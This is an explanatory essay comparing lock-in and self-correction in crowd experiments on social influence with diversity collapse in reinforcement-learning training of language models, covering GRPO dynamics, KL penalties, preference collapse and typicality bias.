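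A smooth, steep curve locks in the worse option only after a large accident, but that option then gets a near-monopoly. With a jump, a tiny accident is enough, but the resulting majority can be slim, and the worse option can't be much worse than the better one. If the jump is 15 points, for instance, the theorem guarantees that lock-in is possible only if fewer than 57.5% of people prefer the better option at a tie.

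### Crowds that corrected themselves

Van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which researchers had made a worse or equally good option look popular, to find out where real crowds lie on such a curve. The oldest are Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which subjects said which of three lines matched another in length. Before they answered, five to eight accomplices of the experimenter gave the same wrong answer.

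| Popular option | Share of earlier choices | Share of next choices |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong line, after unanimous accomplices | 100% | 37% |
| A wrong line, after one person had answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| The wrong one of two urns | 90% | 77% |
| The wrong urn, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions showing over a million signatures, against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter projects with four planted donations, against one | 80% | 66% |
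| A wine, against the same wine with lower ratings | 100% | 66% |
| A wine spoilt with vinegar, against the unspoilt wine | 88% | 17% |

In every row, the popular option got a smaller share of the next choices than of the earlier ones, but the rows are not equally strong evidence. If a unanimous crowd persuades only 37% of people that a wrong line is right, a smaller crowd should not persuade more than half, so lock-in is practically impossible in that case. The spoilt wine case is nearly as clear. A share of 66% is weaker evidence against lock-in, because the curve might still rise above *x* somewhere between 50% and 66%. The Kickstarter figures are also less direct, since van de Rijt calculated them from the number of donations each group of projects received, and donors were not choosing between a pair of projects. However, the planted donations made no detectable difference to how many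 projects reached their funding goal, which also points to correction.

The urn experiment tested a theory that predicts lasting mistakes. Each subject drew a ball in private, saw all the earlier guesses, and was paid for correctly guessing which urn the balls came from. According to the theory, once several people have agreed, a rational subject should ignore their own ball and copy the others. The next subject should do the same, so if the group was wrong, it would stay wrong. In practice, people trusted their own ball more than they should have. This cost some of them money, but their guesses kept giving the group new information.

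Van de Rijt also reexamined the Music Lab experiment with inverted download counts. The inversion swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. In all 20, the worse song's advantage then shrank. The best song started at the bottom of the list in two worlds. Among the second half of listeners after the inversion, it beat the worst song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

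In the original Music Lab worlds, where nobody falsified the counts, van de Rijt compared each song's rank with its rank among independent listeners, separately for the first and second half of the downloads. The correlation rose from the first half to the second in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the experiment with the grid, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Random samples of independent listeners, which show how high the correlation could go without social influence, reached 0.79 in the second half. In the experiment with the ranked list, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for such samples.

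The correction was almost complete in the grid but less so in the list, where popular songs also got the best positions. Only one world, in the list experiment, moved the other way. In that world, a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt admits that this conflicts with self-correction, although it could be noise.

The rising correlation suggests that download counts misled listeners at first and helped them later. Early visitors had little to guide them, so many never played the best songs. As good songs accumulated downloads, later visitors found them more easily. This is consistent with Salganik and colleagues' finding that success is unpredictable. They measured differences in market share, while van de Rijt looked at the order of the songs, and popularity can greatly exaggerate a song's lead while still putting the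 songs in the right order.

### Seven false leads

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They made seven choices, each between two options such as wallpapers, pieces of music, invented presidential candidates or environmental proposals. In each pair, 31% to 41% of people who saw no counts chose the less popular option. Other participants saw a false count that gave this option a lead of roughly 93% to 7%, and the site added their real choices to that count.

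The first hundred people who saw the false counts chose the worse option about half the time. The next hundred chose it somewhat less often. Later participants consistently preferred the better option, and all seven leads disappeared. Over the whole experiment, the worse options got between 34% and 43% of these participants' choices, close to their share among people who saw no counts.

The seven results are good evidence that a false count alone often fails to sustain a majority. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a crowd recovers. Each false lead was little more than a hundred invented choices, against about 3,500 real ones. If people respond only to the percentages, a lead built on ten thousand choices would take roughly a hundred times as long to correct. The participants also got a dollar whatever they chose, and some may have skimmed the counts.

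### Where the worse option kept its majority

Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared this experiment with two others in which people chose between two options in parallel worlds: the study of party lines by Macy and colleagues and a quiz by Frey and van de Rijt (2021). In this comparison, a question counted as showing lock-in if the less appealing option had a majority at the end of at least one world.

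Lock-in occurred in none of Van de Rijt's seven questions, 12 of 30 in the quiz, and 19 of 20 in the party-line experiment. In the party-line experiment, the party less inclined to support a position ended up as its stronger supporter in at least one world. Participants saw only which party was more in favour, not by how much, so a slim majority had the same effect as a large one. People who went against the majority did not visibly weaken it until it changed sides.

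The jump at 50% predicted these results well. Lock-in occurred in 27 of the 28 questions where the jump exceeded the difference in appeal, but in only 5 of the other 29. Estimating the curves from one part of the data and checking another part for lock-in gave similar results. In the quiz, the jump was largest for geometry questions, where many people had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the crowd's.

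The comparison also changes how to interpret van de Rijt's seven corrected leads. Five of those questions showed a jump of 7 to 23 points at 50%, so participants did respond to bare majorities. But the options differed greatly in appeal, by about 19 to 38 points, and the differences were largest on the questions with jumps. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think lock-in would probably have occurred if the options had been more alike. The crowds in that experiment may have corrected themselves because one option was clearly preferable, not because people are generally hard to sway.

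The count of lock-ins is probably somewhat too high, though. Worlds in the quiz had only 100 participants and those in the party-line experiment about 220, so some final majorities might have reversed later. A single world was also enough to count. Yang and Grenier offer separate evidence that a crowd's choices can go in two directions. They examined three experiments in which people chose one after another, including two by Frey and van de Rijt, and looked at questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly alone. When people could see earlier answers, the share of correct answers clustered around two values, one for groups that went right and one for groups that went wrong. When people couldn't see earlier answers, there was a single cluster.

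### What self-correction requires

Van de Rijt limits the argument to choices in which people have some sense of quality and popularity only informs them or puts mild pressure on them to conform. It does not cover cases like Arthur's, where an option becomes more valuable as more people use it. A driver who thinks the left side of the road is better still has to drive on the right if everyone else does. The argument also does not cover communities that punish dissent, where people may follow a norm that most of them dislike.

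The condition that matters most for AI is that unpopular options stay visible and available. Van de Rijt removed this condition in a version of the long experiment where participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded it automatically. The worse option locked in for two of the seven questions, the presidential candidates and the environmental proposals. Those were the only two questions where participants picked the worse option in more than half of their choices.

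A short calculation shows why this restriction is so powerful. Let *c* be the probability that a person picks A when both options are on offer. Both predecessors picked A with probability *x*², and they differed with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so

*f*(*x*) = *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*c*

and *f*(*x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*c* − 1).

If people with a real choice pick A exactly half the time (*c* = 0.5), a false lead of 93% stays at 93%. If both options were always on offer, the same people would give A only 50% of new choices, and the lead would shrink quickly. If *c* is just above 0.5, A moves toward a monopoly. If *c* is 0.4, the better option eventually wins, but the total number of choices must grow about 400,000-fold before A's share falls from 93% to 50%. Recommenders and training runs can resemble this case.

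Milder restrictions seem to do less harm. In Music Lab's ranked list, songs in neighbouring places were almost equally visible, so a better song could move up one place at a time.

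## How reinforcement learning amplifies chance within one training run

A policy that learns from its own answers is similarly restricted, because training can reward only the answers it happens to produce. Many maths problems have several correct solutions, such as one by algebra and one by geometry, and an automatic check rewards them equally. After training, the model may still use one solution almost every time. Researchers call it diversity collapse when a policy concentrates its probability on a few of many acceptable outputs.

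*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) attributes the collapse to a self-reinforcing loop in which chance makes one correct solution slightly more common in the early samples, training makes it more common still, and the other correct solutions eventually become too rare to earn any reward. The loop does appear in simple models. But chance determines which solution dominates mainly when the solutions start out almost equally likely, and the loop slows down as the policy improves.

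### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The analysis concerns GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual method for training on automatic checks. The policy answers the same problem several times, and the check marks each answer 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each mark *R* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the marks) / standard deviation of the marks

The result *A* is the answer's advantage, and it sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. If a share *p* of the group is correct, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A correct answer therefore has the advantage

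(1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

When only one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. When four are right, each has an advantage of 1, and when seven are right, each has 0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group produces no update. Within a group, every correct answer has the same advantage, whether the policy produces that solution constantly or once in a thousand attempts.

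### From an uneven sample to a lost solution

Suppose the policy produces one correct solution to a problem with probability 0.30, a second correct solution with probability 0.20, and a wrong answer the other half of the time. In a group of eight answers, the first solution appears 2.4 times on average and the second 1.6 times. This uneven sampling is the first of four steps in Lochab and colleagues' argument.

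Next comes the update. Each copy of a correct solution contributes the same push, so the total push on a solution is proportional to the number of copies in the sample. The commoner solution gains more, and the ratio between the two widens. Lochab and colleagues give the average change per update as

average change in log(π₁/π₂) = η · *A* · *K* · (π₁ − π₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities, *K* is the number of answers per problem and η is the step size. When half the answers are correct, the advantage *A* is about 1. If η is 0.1, the average change is 0.1 × 1 × 8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which raises the ratio from 1.50 to about 1.62. The wider gap makes the next change larger. If the advantage stayed at 1 and the two solutions together kept half of the probability, the ratio would be almost 9 after ten average updates.

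In the last step, the rarer solution drops out of the samples. A solution with probability 0.01 appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). When it is absent, only its rival gains. Lochab and colleagues put the sampling threshold at a probability of about 1/*K*. They argue that a solution far below this threshold gets practically no feedback and cannot recover.

The formula describes an average, and individual groups vary a lot. In the example, the second solution outnumbers the first in about a quarter of groups, and the update then narrows the gap. Over many updates, these chance reversals can let the second solution overtake the first, especially if the two start close together.

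The average drift does not depend on luck. With unlimited samples, the first solution would still get three pushes for every two the second gets, so its lead would still grow. Chance can create a gap or reverse a small one, and the training method then widens whatever gap exists.

### An arbitrary winner in a toy model

Lochab and colleagues tested the argument on a policy small enough to track exactly. It had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from each of five random seeds. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, one of them came to dominate each run, but which one was arbitrary. The first dominated in three runs, and the second and third in one each. The five runs are like the parallel worlds in the Music Lab experiments.

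The result changed when one output had a head start. The most common output won all five runs when the initial shares of correct answers were 41%, 32% and 27%, and again when they were 57%, 29% and 14%. Five runs are too few to show that a small head start always determines the winner, since an output with a 60% chance of winning each run would win all five about 8% of the time. But the results do suggest that chance has little effect once the starting model produces one output clearly more often than the others.

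I think GRPO only partly resembles a Pólya urn, although the paper describes their dynamics as identical. A colour's lead in the urn stays the same on average, while a solution's lead in GRPO tends to grow. Each new ball also matters less as the urn fills up, whereas a late GRPO update can multiply a solution's odds by as much as an early one with the same advantage.

The urn with stronger feedback (*k* = 2) is a closer match. If the first of two correct solutions has a share *q* of the correct answers, that share grows on average by an amount proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1) per small update. In the urn with *k* = 2, the gap between the next ball's probability and the current share is the same expression divided by *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Both processes therefore push any share above one half towards 1.

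### How far the loss is irreversible

The worked example assumed an advantage of 1, but a correct answer's advantage shrinks as the group's success rate rises. Suppose one solution makes up 60% of the correct answers and another 40%. In a group with *k* correct answers out of *K*, the first solution has on average 0.2*k* more copies than the second, and each copy has an advantage of √((*K* − *k*)/*k*). The average drift is η times the product of these two numbers, or η · 0.2 · √(*k*(*K* − *k*)).

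In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the same square root, divided by the group size, sets the size of GRPO's whole update on a problem. The update is largest when half the answers are right and zero when they are all right or all wrong. The table applies this result to groups of eight answers with a step size of 0.1.

| Policy's success rate | Unanimous groups | Average drift per update |
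|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.074 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.034 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.0004 |

The drift fades mostly because groups with both correct and incorrect answers become rare. A group of eight with a single error still gives its correct answers an advantage of 0.38. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so produce no update.

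Each mixed group also makes its error less likely, so the next mixed group takes longer to arrive. If the policy is right 99% of the time and has only one wrong answer left, doubling the ratio between the 60% solution and the 40% one would take about nine mixed groups, or roughly a thousand updates on the same problem. Lochab and colleagues' experiments with language models went through the set of problems only twice.

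A rare solution may therefore remain at a low probability instead of disappearing. Once nearly every group is unanimous, training does little to make the solution more or less likely. A solution with probability 0.01 would still turn up at least once in 64 answers about 47% of the time.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for a toy problem with several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up choosing a single good option with probability 1. The result applies to endless training and doesn't show how quickly this happens. The GRPO part of the proof also relies on groups that contain both good and bad choices, which keep getting rarer.

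The theorem is more worrying for REINFORCE, an older method that makes any rewarded answer more likely. Without a baseline, REINFORCE keeps updating even after the policy has stopped making mistakes, so chance can keep shifting probability toward one correct solution over the others.

These toy models treat each problem separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Lochab and colleagues trained on batches of 64 problems with eight answers each, or 512 answers per update. A particular solution to one problem has eight chances to appear, whereas a general habit, such as starting with a summary of the question, has 512. If the habit has a probability of 0.01 in each answer, it appears at least once in over 99% of batches.

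The sampling threshold is therefore much lower for general habits than for solutions to a single problem. Sampling luck also averages out over more answers, while the drift towards the more common option remains. The general habits a run ends with probably depend more on the starting model than on chance, so parallel runs should mostly end with the same ones.

### What a KL penalty changes

Lochab and colleagues left out the KL penalty, as many developers do. With the penalty, the best possible policy keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the two solutions in the worked example would stay at 3 to 2. Dang and colleagues prove the same for REINFORCE with a KL penalty, if training converges. This also means that a solution that was rare in the reference model stays rare.

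A real run may stop far from this optimum. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated GRPO on a policy with 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct ones. When the two sets started equally likely, their probabilities diverged, and the imbalance was generally worse with smaller sampling groups.

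They then ran 900 simulations with a KL penalty, some with sets of equal size and some with one smaller set. In 832 of them, one set fell below an average of one sample per group within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6% of those sets rose back above that level in the next 200 updates.

The 92% rate of decline partly reflects the set-up. In the most lopsided version, with groups of eight, the smaller set started at only about 1.5 expected samples per group, so it was already close to zero. However, the sets still separated even though the policy began with a success rate of over 90%. Fading drift slows the collapse but doesn't reliably prevent it when the same problem comes up hundreds of times.

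The recovery rate is low because, in these toy policies, the penalty's push on a response is multiplied by the response's current probability, so the push weakens as the response gets rarer. Recovery under a small penalty could take far longer than 200 updates. Li and colleagues therefore show that recovery is slow, which matters in a run of limited length, but they do not show that it is impossible.

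### Earlier work on committal updates

Before GRPO, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) described in *Beyond variance reduction* how a policy can trap itself through committal behaviour, in which updates make it repeat whatever it has just done, regardless of quality. In their simplest example, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The algorithm subtracts a fixed baseline from each reward before updating. With a baseline of −1, the worse action counts as +1, so trying it makes it more likely to be chosen again.

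In 100 runs of this example at each of three step sizes, the share that had settled on the worse action after 200 steps was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Chance locked these runs into a plainly worse option even though every reward the policy received was correct.

GRPO avoids this problem. Its baseline is the group's average mark, so a wrong answer never becomes more likely just because it was sampled. But the policy can still miss a better solution that is too rare to sample, or settle on the worse of two solutions that get the same mark, such as a clumsy proof rather than a clear one. This is lock-in if the training was meant to produce clear proofs.

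Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) defined a measure of committal behaviour in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. If the policy happens to choose the same action at every step, and the probability of choosing any other action shrinks like 1/*t*^α after *t* steps, then the exponent α is the committal rate. They proved that an algorithm can be sure of finding the best action only if this rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

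A calculation shows why 1 is the dividing line. If the probability of trying another action at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², the chance of never trying one is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2. If the probability is 1/(*t* + 1), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which falls to zero, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually.

The standard policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to learn faster, has an infinite rate in its basic form and can get stuck permanently. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why practical algorithms based on the natural policy gradient give different results with different random seeds.

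Their theory assumes a single best action, so it does not cover choices between equally good ones. When there is a single best action, training can avoid getting stuck on a worse one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient finds the best action with certainty if the baseline is the policy's current average reward and the step sizes are suitably controlled. Each action's probability then falls no faster than about 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so the policy keeps trying every action.

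That can still be very slow. An action whose probability at step *t* is exactly 1/*t* is tried about 14 times in the first million steps. A better action can recover from so few tries because each one brings an above-average reward, but an equally good action gets no extra reward and so has no comparable way to recover.

Chung and colleagues also studied a remedy in which a separate rule chooses the actions to try. They proved that the policy converges to the best action if this rule tries every action often enough. The rule's minimum probability of trying any action may fall over time, but it must fall more slowly than 1/√*t*.

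This corresponds to van de Rijt's condition that unpopular options stay available. A group of eight answers restricts GRPO much as the picks of two predecessors restricted participants in that experiment, because a solution missing from the group gets no reward, however good it is.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers often measure diversity collapse by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Lochab and colleagues report that GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B on single attempts, but that the base model did better when both had many attempts. Li and colleagues found no such loss on average at eight attempts in two smaller models. Across six benchmarks, pass@8 rose from 44.2% to 45.4% in one and from 59.9% to 60.2% in the other.

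But pass@*k* is an indirect test of the loop, because for a single problem it depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. A policy that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@*k* whether it uses one correct solution or twenty. A fall in pass@*k* means some problems have become harder for the model to solve at all. Narrower habits could cause this, for instance if the favoured method works on most problems but fails on some, but growing confidence in wrong answers could also cause it.

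*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) takes a more direct approach by tracking individual solutions. It ranks correct solutions by their probability before training and checks which ones GRPO made more likely. The more common a solution was at the start, the more often its probability rose, and the probability of the rarest correct solutions almost never did.

*F-GRPO* (2026) tracks the five least likely correct solutions to each of 97 problems. With eight samples per problem, these solutions had less total probability after ordinary GRPO than after a modified version on 89 of the problems. This result compares two training methods, so it does not by itself show how much probability the solutions lost during training.

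Both results are consistent with the loop, but they also suggest that the starting model determined most of the solutions that became dominant. Neither measurement tests whether a second run would reinforce the same solutions.

Diversity can also fall without such a loop. Dang and colleagues trained the model Gemma-2-2B to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions. Its answers and methods became less varied as training went on, even though none of the training data came from the model's own samples. Developers often use this kind of training before reinforcement learning, so a model that is narrow after GRPO may have lost its variety before GRPO began.

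Reinforcement learning also does not always end with a single method. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that a model can learn to use different strategies for different types of problem, if its earlier training data contained those strategies. The paper also cites one study in which models settled on the most accurate strategy. In another study it cites, they settled on a single output format that was not always the best, which does look like an arbitrary habit.

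Random rewards can help separate luck from merit. Under the simple GRPO formula, they should cause no drift on average, because every answer is as likely to score above the group's average as below it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that random rewards have nevertheless improved reasoning in Qwen models. It proposes that training on a narrow range of problems can strengthen answers that were already likely, even when the reward carries no information. If so, the four steps don't fully explain the effect.

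*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints of the model OLMo-2-7B on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. Luck in the sampling cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every checkpoint, so the difference must come from the starting models.

Repeating a training run with new random seeds is the closest equivalent of parallel worlds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) did this for political preferences, with three seeds for each of three models and five training methods, some of which used GRPO. Where the training data leaned towards one party, all three seeds produced the same pattern of amplification, although the exact scores varied. Three seeds could easily miss an occasional reversal, but their agreement suggests that the pattern came from the data rather than from chance.

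Runs can also diverge from one another because of technical faults. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to play games in which players can cooperate or defect. In one game, six of eight seeds learned to earn higher rewards, while the other two ended up with the reward for constant defection. In the two failed runs, the probabilities used in training had stopped matching the ones the model used to generate its answers, which corrupted the updates. Judged by their rewards alone, these runs look like policies trapped by early bad luck.

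## How slight preferences become dominant habits without chance

When a user asks for a random weekday, the language model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*. This habit is arbitrary, since any other day would do just as well. Wednesday may have gotten ahead by luck, and training then amplified its lead. But training could also have turned a slight, steady preference for Wednesday into a near-certainty, in which case every rerun of the training would produce the same habit.

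### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))

where both sums run over all possible answers *y*. Since *r*(*y*) equals β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) / (π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

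The terms π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) do not add up to one, but dividing each by their total *Z* gives a probability distribution, π*. In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*, which is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too, so it cannot collapse onto a single answer. However, the probability left for the other answers can be tiny.

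### A preference of 51 to 49

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 51% of raters prefer the answer "coffee" while 49% prefer "tea". Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log of the odds that people prefer one answer to another equals the difference between the two rewards. Coffee's reward is therefore higher by log(51/49), or about 0.04. Under the best policy,

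π*(coffee)/π*(tea) = π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea) × (51/49)^(1/β)

The table shows coffee's share of the two answers for three reference models.

| β | Reference model gives coffee 50% | Reference model gives coffee 80% | Reference model gives coffee 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 81% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 99.5% | 93% |

If the reference model is evenly split, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split. At a β of 0.01, the exponent is 100, and coffee's tiny advantage becomes near-total dominance. The calculation involves no chance, so every run that reached the optimum would produce the same split.

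Bias in the reference model carries over to the trained model. If the reference model suggests coffee only 20% of the time, the trained model suggests it only 21% of the time when β is 1, even though raters slightly prefer it. Coffee becomes the majority answer only when β falls below about 0.029. A large β therefore preserves the reference model's bias, while a small β exaggerates the raters' preferences. No single β reproduces the raters' split for every pair of answers.

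The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If developers drop the penalty, β is zero and the best policy suggests coffee every time. But a reward difference of 0.04 changes the policy slowly, so a real run may stop long before the policy reaches 98%. In a short run, random variation in sampling could even outweigh such a small preference.

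### Preference collapse

The 51 to 49 example comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to show what happens without a penalty. The paper mainly criticises the penalty itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that if people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, a model might express a preference of 90 to 10. With β at 1, this happens if the reference model favours apples by about 79 to 21. The distortion occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores a minority's preference.

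Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are that lopsided by generating pairs of answers to the same prompts with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave nearly all of the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since every additional word makes an exact text less probable. This weakens the evidence for collapse, because a long answer that recommends tea may be far less probable than a short one that recommends coffee, even if the model recommends tea half the time across all wordings.

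Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(*y*) for each answer, which is larger for rarer answers. The best policy is then proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)), so a preference of 51 to 49 stays at 51 to 49 regardless of the reference model. In practice, the method first produced gibberish. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300 for OPT-1.3B. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model may not score them low enough to exclude them. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

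They measured success by how far a model's relative probabilities for two answers departed from the reward model's preferences. In the best comparisons, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But entropy, their measure of diversity, also fell in those comparisons, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, while answers became more than twice as long. Matching is also the wrong aim for some questions. If 30% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matches them gives that answer 30% of the time.

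### Later explanations of the collapse

Later papers attribute more of the collapse to the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes count for more. Probabilities then settle in proportion to rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 end up with probabilities of 51% and 49%.

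*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that the KL penalty's protection of equally rewarded answers matters little in practice, because different problem-solving strategies are unlikely to have exactly equal average rewards. For example, one method might reach the right answer 90% of the time and another 89%, and a small β would greatly enlarge that difference. The paper concludes that large rewards can also overwhelm two other measures of distance from the reference model.

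Even when all correct answers earn equal rewards, a few may come to dominate. Ideally, training on an automatic check would remove the reference model's wrong answers and keep its right ones in their old proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent this distribution exactly. With a small β, avoiding errors matters so much that the network does better by repeating a few safe answers. Always giving one answer *y* produces a KL divergence of −log π_ref(*y*), so the correct answer with the smallest divergence is the one the reference model finds most probable. That answer would again be the same in every run. The paper's prediction is qualitative, so it does not specify how small β has to be.

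However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. The output can be either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

The preference for coffee could reflect what people enjoy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a less welcome source of slight preferences, which is that raters favour text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily read statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues call the result typicality bias, and they write the reward as

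*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*)

Here *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, and the reference model's probability stands in for familiarity. The number α measures the strength of the bias. In the formula for the best policy, the second term becomes π_ref(*y*) to the power α/β, so

π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the reference model tells them in a ratio of 60 to 40. Without typicality bias, training preserves the ratio. With it, training always increases the share of the joke that was already more common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 69 to 31. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the ratio becomes 88 to 12.

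Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

These estimates are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the estimates use an average per token (a word or part of one), so 0.57 can't go straight into the exponent. Correctness is also just one part of quality. A clearly written answer may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case raters are not mistaken to prefer it.

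Typicality bias is the closest thing in preference training to a visible download count, because common answers get a higher score for being common. But raters find these answers familiar because of text they read before the training run began. As long as the reference model and the raters stay the same, the bias favors common answers by a constant amount and doesn't reinforce itself.

It also can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by successive versions of Tulu-3, a model whose developers published its intermediate stages:

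| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Raw text-predicting model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After training on comparisons | 10.8% |

More than half of the diversity disappeared before training used any comparisons. Other evidence is mixed. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites research in which diversity fell at every stage, whereas *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which only training on comparisons reduced it. In that study, 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test ended up with answers that all had the same meaning. That may be the right outcome for a question with one true answer.

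### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but for a request for several jokes with probabilities it is a varied set, which the model can base on what it learned before preference training.

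In one example, a model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". All three ordinary attempts began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, one story began with a friend's e-mail, another with the last star going out, and a third with the music stopping at a dance.

Verbalized Sampling raised the measured diversity of poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With the version of Tulu-3 trained on comparisons, it brought the diversity of poems back to about 30%. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges rated pairs of ordinary jokes at 1.83 and pairs from Verbalized Sampling at 3.01.

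But jokes requested as a plain list scored 2.93, so the stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% with them and 92.4% without.

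The results show that much of the variety survives training but that the ordinary prompt doesn't bring it out. Qwen3's preference for Wednesday may likewise be weak evidence of whether it can name the other six days.

### What a second run can show

Parallel runs should produce different winners if the outcome depends on luck and the same winner if there is a shared cause, but a few runs can also agree by luck. If two winners are equally likely, three runs all agree a quarter of the time. If seven are equally likely, as with the weekdays, three runs all agree about 2% of the time, so agreement is much stronger evidence of a shared cause when there are many options.

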